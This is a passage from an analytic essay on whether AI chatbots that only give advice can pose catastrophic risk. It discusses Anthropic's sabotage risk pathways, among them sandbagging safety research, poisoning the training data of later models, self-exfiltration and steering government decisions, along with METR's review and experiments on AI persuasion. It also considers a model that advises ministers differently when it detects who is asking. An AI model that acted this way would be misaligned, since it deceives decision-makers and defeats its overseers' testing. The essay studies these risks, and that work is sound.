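Rival models may also make the same mistakes, because developers train them on overlapping text. Suppose the official consults three chatbots, each of which is right 80% of the time, and follows the majority. She will be right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if all three always make the same errors. In the second case, their agreement will also give her more confidence than it should. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. A misaligned goal that arose in one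 company's model may not exist in another's, so competition may work better against such goals than against shared mistakes, unless the models collude.

### If AI advice became better than any human's

Sceptics can accept that each of these defences sometimes fails and still think they are strong together. Suppose half of an AI's bad recommendations get a hearing, half of those convince the listener, half of those get past her other advisers, and half of those escape correction by anyone else. Then only one in sixteen leads to action. An agent with access to the ministry's accounts could move the money without persuading anybody. Sceptics therefore conclude that only systems that can act directly could cause a catastrophe, and that it matters little whether a chatbot pursues the same goal across conversations.

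*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) gives this view some support as applied to current AI. Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional persuader, because he gives more weight to its modest visible effects in the world than to its laboratory results. But the one-in-sixteen figure assumes that the four defences fail independently. Someone who trusts her chatbot is more likely to consult it, believe it, prefer it to her other advisers and dismiss its critics. If trust makes all four defences fail together, the figure could be much closer to one in two.

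Very good advice would produce that kind of trust. Suppose the official picks the right one of two options 70% of the time, her chatbot does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chatbot is right in only 56% of cases, so she loses little accuracy by following her own judgement. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, it is right in 89% of their disagreements. She can still overrule it, but she would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten, and she may have no way of recognising the exceptions.

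The reader who compared AIs to technical advisers thinks the comparison fails if decision-makers can no longer understand the issues, even with help from advisers who disagree, and if the simple default choices become catastrophic. They would then have to defer to AI on a massive scale. The reader would call this a temptation to defer to competence, and thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for it. The distinction is useful because an AI with no special talent for changing minds could still end up deciding a great deal. But an AI has the same leverage whatever makes people follow its advice. Where people have to defer in this way, sceptics would have to accept that advice carries leverage, and that it matters whether the adviser pursues the same goal every time someone asks.

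## The view that stakes depend on who is listening

Most people who defer to a chatbot are making small decisions. On the middle view, the same model is therefore low-stakes for nearly everyone but high-stakes for a minister, a central banker or an AI researcher.

### A test for listeners

Job titles are a poor guide to which listeners matter, since even a minister may only want help with a birthday toast. A better test looks at the listener's power over the matter in question, how far she relies on the answer, and whether anyone has a chance to check it. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure:

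expected harm from a bad answer = harm if the decision goes wrong × chance that the answer changes the decision × chance that nobody catches the mistake in time

If any one of these is close to zero, the conversation is low-stakes however large the others are. Here is the test applied to four invented users of the same chatbot:

| User and question | Power | Reliance | Chance to check | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
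| A student asks how vaccines work | Almost none | High | Good: a teacher marks the essay | Low |
| A health minister asks whether to fund laboratories or a stockpile | Very large | Moderate: she has other advisers | Fair: the treasury and parliament see the decision, but not the chat | High if the answer could settle the matter |
| A central banker asks whether to rescue a failing bank | Very large | Low in normal times, higher in a crisis | Good in normal times, poor over a weekend | High in a crisis |
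| An AI researcher asks whether an odd result in a safety test is just a bug | Small on paper | High | Poor: nobody else may look at the result | Possibly the highest |

The stakes of advising the central banker can change quickly. In an ordinary month she casts one vote on a committee that has staff forecasts, so bad advice would have to get past the other members and the forecasts. When a large bank is failing on a Saturday, she may have only until Monday morning to decide and only a few colleagues to consult, and her decision is hard to reverse once markets have reacted.

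The researcher has the least formal authority of the three professionals, but misleading her could still do the most harm. Suppose a wrong decision by the minister would kill 10,000 people, with a 10% chance that the chatbot's answer changes her mind and a 10% chance that nobody catches the mistake. A bad answer would then cause 100 deaths on average. Suppose the researcher's mistake would let a flawed model through and kill 2,000 people, but she accepts the chatbot's explanation half the time and nobody else catches half of those errors. A bad answer to her would cause 500 deaths on average. These figures are made up, but they show why a list of important people would leave out some high-stakes conversations.

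Such a list would also miss people who make no decisions. If a junior analyst asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence on outbreak surveillance, and the summary goes into the minister's briefing almost unchanged, the minister is in effect listening to the chatbot without knowing it. The test therefore has to consider whoever acts on the chatbot's answer.

Correlated advice is harder for the middle view to account for, because its test applies to one listener at a time. Suppose ten million parents ask about a vaccine and the chatbot's answer puts off 1% of them. That leaves at least 100,000 children unprotected, although no single parent comes close to passing the test. A defender could treat everyone who asks the same question as one very powerful listener. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the defender would then have to give up the idea that only a few important people need attention.

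### One developer's list

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried several times to identify where a misaligned AI could contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from models deployed as of summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) listed nine pathways to such harm, including research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed eight, and the August edition kept them under slightly different names.

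Six of the eight pathways begin inside Anthropic. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage a few important experiments, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without supervision. The other two go through rival developers and governments. The list doesn't include central banks or the general public.

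AI companies dominate the list because a model used heavily inside one could affect how the company trains the model's successors and what evidence it has about their safety. The resulting harm might come much later and through a different system. In February, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of some other global catastrophe, for example by half. A model that raised that chance from 2% to 3% would count, even if it never hurt anyone directly. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a similar focus. It assesses misalignment risks from agents working inside AI developers, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

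Governments are on the list because of what Anthropic calls decision sabotage, in which a model strongly influences which information and ideas reach important decision-makers, and uses that influence to steer government actions towards its own interests. In February, Anthropic thought that use in governments accounted for most of the risk that didn't come from use at AI developers.

#### Does advice count as a powerful affordance?

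Anthropic's general definition of sabotage concerns a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization". An affordance is something a model's position allows it to do, such as editing code or approving a payment. It is unclear whether answering a minister's questions counts as an affordance.

Decision sabotage suggests that chat-only AI belongs among high-stakes deployments, because a model can shape what a minister believes without any tools. The research pathways also involve conversation. One of Anthropic's examples of deliberately poor safety research is a false conclusion on a question where people rely heavily on the model's judgement, even one as small as what is causing a bug. Anthropic also considers that a model might persuade its researchers that suspicious results are nothing to worry about. The hypothetical researcher with an odd test result could receive either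 kind of answer in an ordinary chat window.

Other passages point towards agents. The main example in the threat description is writing large amounts of critical code. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations concern systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals autonomously to a moderate degree. A chat-only adviser might meet the reliance condition, but unless a minister's attention counts as a sensitive asset, it has no access to any.

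The most natural reading is that advice counts as high-stakes once an organisation depends on it, but a single question typed into a consumer app doesn't. This is close to the listener test. Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review and rework everything they produce. It thinks a catastrophe is highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with as little oversight as senior employees get. Much of the difference between these cases is in how much people rely on the models and how much chance they have to check the work.

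The two approaches differ on how much influence a model would need to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects that a model would have to choose carefully what to show decision-makers and their advisers across many interactions to steer key government decisions. It found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, had a goal consistent enough for that, so it considered this pathway largely ruled out. But Rushing's politician could lose her best adviser because of one well-placed lie. If a single answer is sometimes enough, the lack of a consistent goal is less reassuring, because a model that rarely misbehaved could still do so in a high-stakes conversation.

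Innocent errors are another difficulty. Anthropic's February account of the threat included innocent errors in particularly high-stakes situations, as well as dangerous goals. The August account leaves out such errors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique of that edition by the blogger thezvi. The narrower scope makes misalignment easier to discuss, but it excludes cases such as twenty ministries all buying the wrong thing because of the same model's error.

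#### Why outside use gets a lower rating

In February, Anthropic said it worried less about governments than about itself, partly because of the absence of a suitable goal and partly because governments would probably make more limited use of its models. Legislatures and similar bodies are slow to adopt new technology, and AI models didn't have a public reputation for being highly reliable. Anthropic also thought a government might notice clumsy or inexplicable recommendations, but gave this little weight because Anthropic can see much less of what happens outside the company.

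The argument that adoption will be slow is more reasonable for institutions than for individuals. A parliament may take years to approve an AI system for official use, but its members can use a chatbot on their phones at any time, as some officials already do. Chatbots' reputation for unreliability also limits their influence, but better models will remove that protection, and an official may come to trust her own chatbot long before the public considers chatbots reliable.

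Anthropic seems to recognise that its assessment depends on how officials behave. It listed the claims its February conclusions depended on, including that no major government relied on Claude heavily enough for it to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that any language model had such a role in a major government that used Claude would have put the assessment in doubt. This is in effect a listener test for a whole state, and it would be hard to apply because heavy reliance could build up through thousands of private chats before anyone had evidence of it.

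The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one identified only as Model 2. Anthropic again considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company, on the grounds that outside use is probably smaller in volume and more cautious. But it describes harm from outside use as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which is weaker than the "likely" it uses for internal cases.

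The volume argument works better for agents than for conversation. One AI company may well give agents more sensitive technical work than any ministry does, but far more chats happen outside Anthropic than inside it. Neither total matters much for the listener test, because a single minister who asked one question could add a good deal to the risk while barely changing the volume of outside use.

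#### METR's review and a wider objection

METR reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

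METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

This matters for the government pathway, where Anthropic's best argument in February was that its model had no relevant goal. If the real protection is limited ability, it will weaken as models improve, and it may weaken sooner for advice than for some kinds of technical sabotage. Anthropic rated decision sabotage as moderately complex, but rated planting useful backdoors in code and copying a model out of the company undetected as highly complex.

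Another objection is that the danger is partly defined by the same list that is used to identify it. In the August edition, as thezvi paraphrases it, misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways, and high-stakes if it does contribute to one. He would like both terms to be more general, and doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. Under the narrow definition, however bad the resulting crash, an AI that misled a central banker during a crisis would be in a high-stakes setting only if the case also fell under government decisions.

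He also thinks Anthropic's rating is too low. The company raised it from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but he is inclined to say "medium". We can infer little about chat from either rating, because both cover all the pathways together and the incidents behind the change involved AI systems acting directly on computers.

### How others classify influence

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, autonomous AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped the category when it revised the framework in April 2025. Under the revision, it tracked only capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to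 be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left persuasion to its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

That choice makes sense if the danger of conversation is mostly propaganda, which works slowly and leaves other people time to answer it. It makes less sense for the minister and the central banker, whose decisions could be both sudden and irreversible. Neither is the target of a campaign; they asked for advice. A ban on using chatbots for lobbying does not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice when no lobbyist is involved.

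Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models. The threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in identified high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. This treats conversation as potentially dangerous even without tools, and makes the danger depend on the setting, much as the listener test does. But someone has to identify the settings first, and they could easily overlook the AI researcher with an odd test result.

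Google DeepMind presented the threshold as one for misuse, in which a person uses the model's abilities to do harm. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, covers the opposite case and leaves aside threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. The minister gets a slanted answer whether a foreign agency or the model's own goal caused it. But the difference matters to the developer, because looking for malicious customers won't reveal a goal that came from training.

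The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the broadest category. Its description of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The description emphasises conversations with many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Because it includes both kinds of target, it covers the case of the ten million parents, which the listener test handles badly. Providers who follow the code must always assess harmful manipulation, which implies that talk can be a systemic risk by itself.

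Even this category is about manipulation, so a sincere error doesn't fit easily. A model that overrates stockpiles because of a bias in its training data isn't strategically distorting anyone's beliefs. The case of the twenty ministries therefore doesn't fit well into any of these schemes, although their mistake could be the most damaging one in this section.

### When nobody knows who is asking

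The listener test is harder to apply to real users than to invented ones, because a chatbot company usually doesn't know who its users are. The minister may use a personal account with a nickname, and her question about laboratories may look just like a student's. She may have good security reasons not to say who she is, and anyone who wants special treatment can claim to be a minister.

Detecting such listeners automatically would be difficult because they are so rare. If one in a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asks about a decision that could hurt thousands of people, as assumed earlier, that is 1,200 users. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,188 of them, along with about 12 million other people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged users would be such a listener.

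Whether this is a serious problem depends on what happens next. Refusing to help 12 million people to protect 1,188 would be absurd. Showing all of them the best case for the other option would do little harm, and students might benefit from it too. But the extra material would have to come from a source other than the original model, because a misaligned chatbot that steers the minister toward stockpiles can't be trusted to write the argument for laboratories.

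Another answer is to classify deployments instead of individuals. A developer knows when it has sold a system to a ministry and can test that version separately. Anthropic did this on a small scale in February with Claude Gov, a model adjusted to refuse less often in classified government work. Automated tests found little or no change in deception or sabotage, though the model was more willing to comply with requests that would ordinarily count as misuse. Anthropic also acknowledged that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder. A separate government model also protects only the officials who use it.

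A developer could also hold the whole model to the standard needed for its most powerful listener. The developer would then not have to identify who is listening. Engineers already do something similar with bridges, which must hold the heaviest lorry allowed on them even if most of the traffic is cars. This approach would bring the middle view close to the view that conversation alone is enough to make a deployment high-stakes. If any chat might be with a minister, chat in general is a high-stakes deployment when deciding how carefully to test the model.

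I think this is the right conclusion for developers, mainly because the model may know more about the listener than the company does. A minister who never gives her name might still paste in a cabinet paper or mention tomorrow's vote. A model with a goal could then behave well with nearly everyone and give slanted advice only when it would matter, in which case tests with ordinary users would give a false sense of security. Thezvi similarly objects to treating misalignment as less worrying when it appears only in some contexts, because the model might have a lot to gain in those contexts.

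Developers can test whether a model advises powerful people differently by asking it the same question with different clues about who is asking. If it recommends laboratories to a student and stockpiles to someone who seems to be a minister, without a good reason for the difference, something is wrong. The method has limits, because the model might realise that the minister is invented, and it could have a hidden preference on any of many subjects. But developers don't need to find out who any real user is.

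The listeners' own institutions know who they are. A central bank, for example, knows who is in the room during a crisis, and it can require a second source for any advice that might decide the outcome, or ask officials to record when they consulted a chatbot. Such rules would work best for formal decisions that institutions already watch closely. They would help less with a minister who tries out an idea with a chatbot on her phone the night before a meeting and arrives believing the idea is her own.

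## How far persuasive AI moves people in experiments

A chatbot can influence a minister's ideas only if a short conversation can change her mind. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's views, mostly by having paid volunteers discuss a political question with a language model for about ten minutes. In almost all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the model a side and told it to be persuasive. The results therefore measure how well models persuade when instructed to, but not how often they would try without that instruction.

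### AI against champion debaters

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, then rated the proposal again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

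| Persuaders | Preparation | Attitude shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours of research and eight of coaching | 9.7 |
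| Six AI models | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

To motivate the humans, the researchers paid £1,000 to the best in each expert group, and paid the debaters more for each conversation in which they did well relative to the AI. They also built a coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in them. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, the best of the 275 people had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's average.

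The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

This makes it harder to draw conclusions about real advisers. The debaters had to write every message during the chat and couldn't paste anything in, whereas a treasury economist can send the health official a paper that took a month to write. The debaters were also strangers to the people they talked to, and an adviser the official has trusted for years might be more persuasive.

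*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first compared four models with a 30-to-60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, support for the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who saw the campaign video and 20.3 points higher among those who chatted with a model.

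On a second issue, the models argued against raising the federal minimum wage and increased opposition by 13.6 points. An advertisement increased it by 5.9 points in an earlier experiment, after adjustment for differences between the two samples. The comparison relies on that earlier experiment because a technical fault replaced the advertisement in this one with a blank page.

These percentages are the share of people who ended up on the model's side, so they can't be compared directly with the debaters' points on a 100-point scale. The model also wrote 614 words in a typical chat, several times what anyone can say in a minute, so the experiment doesn't show that a conversation beats an advertisement of the same length. A campaign may not care why the chat works better, as long as people agree to have one.

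Persuasion also depends on how firmly people hold a view. In another experiment, models argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,000 American adults, and preferences moved by only a couple of points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was still substantially more than he would expect from traditional campaign advertisements. A choice between laboratories and vaccine stockpiles is probably closer to the policy questions than to a presidential election, since few people tie their identity to outbreak surveillance.

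### Many claims, delivered quickly

The debaters' tie with the slowed AI suggests that AI's advantage lies in how much it can say. Hackenburg and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Two methods well regarded by campaigners did worse than that simple instruction. One recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, relies on sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

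Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, even though they were the same size and differed only in how OpenAI had refined them after the main training. A developer could therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without intending to.

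The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade a participant most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match the GPT-4o of August 2024. They estimated that combining the best choices of model, instructions and training would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

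The contest with the debaters fits this account. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the AI at full speed and about 12 from the slowed version. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for it, they found no clear difference between AI and humans.

Slowing the AI also shortened its messages and made people wait, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The researchers also can't tell why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. The health official would have a good reason to change her mind if she learned the one relevant fact about laboratories,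 but not if she was just impressed by 37 claims she hadn't checked.

Other experiments suggest that a model needs facts to persuade people but may not need many. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They had a model argue against the theory and removed possible causes of its success one at a time. Only forbidding the model from using evidence and reasoning substantially weakened the effect. Halving the length of its replies, telling it to inform instead of persuade, and replacing the conversation with one tailored message each made no clear difference.

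Three differences could reconcile this with the tie. Halving replies is much milder than cutting them by four-fifths and adding a delay of a minute and a half. With groups of roughly 130 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of about half the effect or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. The believers had also explained their reasons before the chat began, so the model may have needed only the few facts that answered those reasons, whereas someone arguing about housing policy with a stranger has to guess which facts will matter.

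The results also vary between models. Chen and colleagues borrowed the instruction to use facts and evidence, which raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to do something concrete, such as calling a state representative. Conversations with more of these appeals showed larger shifts, while those with more sources and numbers did not. This may be partly because a model urges action when someone already seems convinced. Even so, these results are a reason to doubt that more information always persuades better.

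Persuasion also depends on how much people argue back, and Tomaino's participants argued less when they thought their partner was an AI. Tomaino reports that people in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and that many thought its position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar difference with real human persuaders. People contradicted their partner in 29% of conversations with a language model and 39% of those with a human, although the human conversations came from only one of the paper's four experiments.

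The debaters' defeat is hard to explain by a belief that arguing with a machine is pointless, because nobody had told those participants whether they were talking to one, though some may have guessed. Speed might have a similar effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to question each claim. An official who gets 300 words the instant she asks a question may dispute one claim and leave the rest unchallenged.

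### From opinions to actions

Opinions affect policy only when people act on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form.

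The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also changed opinions of the petitions, but there was no detectable correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both are indistinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies produced the largest, 23.7 points.

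Part of the explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Suppose the health official has favoured laboratories for months but hasn't approved them. A chatbot could lead her to sign the order without changing her opinion, and a survey of attitudes would show no influence.

The lack of correlation is across versions of a chatbot, not across individuals, so it doesn't show that changing someone's mind leaves their behaviour unchanged. All eight strategies in the second experiment also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation in which to detect a correlation. But the result does undermine the habit of testing chatbots on opinions and assuming that the most persuasive one will also be best at getting people to act.

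In the fourth of their experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured charitable donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

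The sums are tiny, and people may give away a bonus they have only just received more readily than their savings. Signing a petition also requires little sacrifice. Neither experiment tested anything close to an official's decision to move a ministry's budget, which the official has to defend to colleagues and the public.

Most of the influence also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies once more, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. More of the effect lasted over a shorter period in the 2025 experiments, where Hackenburg and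 colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Because the persuasive effect fades, it is seriously limited as a way to change a vote next year. Fading offers less protection when someone decides soon after the conversation, like the central banker who has a weekend to deal with a failing bank. Daily chatbot use might also reinforce people's opinions before they fade, but researchers have not yet tested this.

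### Whether the truth persuades better

In four experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that AI had no consistent advantage when it argued for the truth, even though more facts should support the true side. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for a theory or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. A fact-check had classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

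Arguing against false theories worked better than arguing for them in two respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. So the model led many people to think there might be some truth in a false theory, but was less likely to turn doubters into firm believers. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. The proportion who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it, whichever model made it.

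People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. That caution would help if the official had to publish the chatbot's argument, but she can approve the stockpile and give her colleagues a different reason.

Participants were poor at noticing when a model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, their answers were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

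Making a model more persuasive may also make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since explicitly telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. More likely, a model that tries to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of accurate ones. A chatbot with no intention of deceiving the official could therefore give her more false figures because its developer had made it more persuasive.

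### Accuracy, disclosure and warnings

One remedy is to tell the model to be truthful. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

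When the model did comply, it kept almost two-thirds of its usual effect. It could still choose true facts that looked suspicious and leave out the context that explained them, like the adviser who praises the second-best plan to the health official and never mentions the best one. Checking each claim would not expose the model or the adviser. The instruction also works only if the model follows it, so it is a better defence against careless models and dishonest customers than against a model with its own goal.

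A different approach is to show people the chatbot's instructions, which halved its effect in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They can't say whether learning the chatbot's position, its method or its orders to hide its aim made the difference. They also required everyone to stay for at least two exchanges, so such a notice could have a larger effect in practice if people who saw it closed the window.

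In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some believers in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and the debunking worked about as well as it did without the warning. The notice was plainer and didn't mention concealment, which may explain the different result. It may also be that knowing about an agenda makes people discount arguments on a contested policy but doesn't help them much against direct evidence that they are wrong. If so, disclosure would work best on contested policies, where it is most useful.

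The most relevant result for a misaligned model whose goal nobody knows comes from Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to a model that would argue against their views, some of the 3,208 American participants read a short general warning that language models can make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Adding to the warning which way the model would argue made no detectable difference, and the warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

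A warning that works without naming a goal could go on every chatbot. But the baseline effects were modest, so halving them reduced persuasion by only about two points on average. Participants also read the warning right before the conversation, and people who saw it every day might stop noticing it, as they do with most notices on screens.

The experiments don't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones, which matters for advice. Suppose a chatbot gives an official ten recommendations, nine good and one bad. If all ten matter equally, a warning that halved their influence would leave her worse off, because she would lose half the benefit of the nine good ones to avoid half the harm of the bad one. The warning would help only if the bad recommendation did more harm than the other nine did good. That might be true of decisions about outbreaks and failing banks, where a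 warning makes most sense.

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, as were more educated people to a small degree, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. This is some evidence against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users might be especially vulnerable. It offers little reassurance about an official who uses a chatbot constantly because she trusts it, since that trust may make her easier to persuade.

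### Ability and inclination

All these effects depend on the model trying to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with those of people who only read information cards. A model could score high on either measure and low on the other.

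An average effect can hide how persuasive a chatbot is when it tries. Suppose a chatbot can move people by 12 points but tries to in only one conversation in a thousand. Its average effect would be 0.012 points, too small for a survey to detect. This would be a small problem if those conversations were random, but a more serious one if they were all with government ministers, and the average could be the same in both cases.

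The experiments so far show more about whether models will persuade people when instructed to than about whether they are inclined to do so on their own. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues, models followed instructions to persuade in nearly every conversation. Costello and colleagues set a harder test by asking four models to promote a conspiracy theory, with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This shows that developers can build a model that resists such instructions, but also that whoever writes the instructions for most models can get them to persuade people simply by telling them to.

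Giving a model no side to argue comes closer to testing its own inclination. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for feminism with some participants, argued against it with others, and had no position to defend with the rest. Opinions in this last group still moved towards feminism. The model flattered and accommodated almost everyone, but this was not associated with changes of opinion.

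All three groups talked to the AI, so some of the change in their views could have come from spending time on the subject. If the model caused the change, it did so without anyone asking it to, and everyone who raised the topic would be exposed to the same influence.

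## Whether the influence appears in ordinary use

Most of these experiments assigned people a subject to discuss with an AI that was instructed to argue about it. Ordinary users pick their own subjects, and few open a chatbot to debate feminism or the minimum wage. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can change people's minds when it may argue about a subject only if they raise it.

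### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

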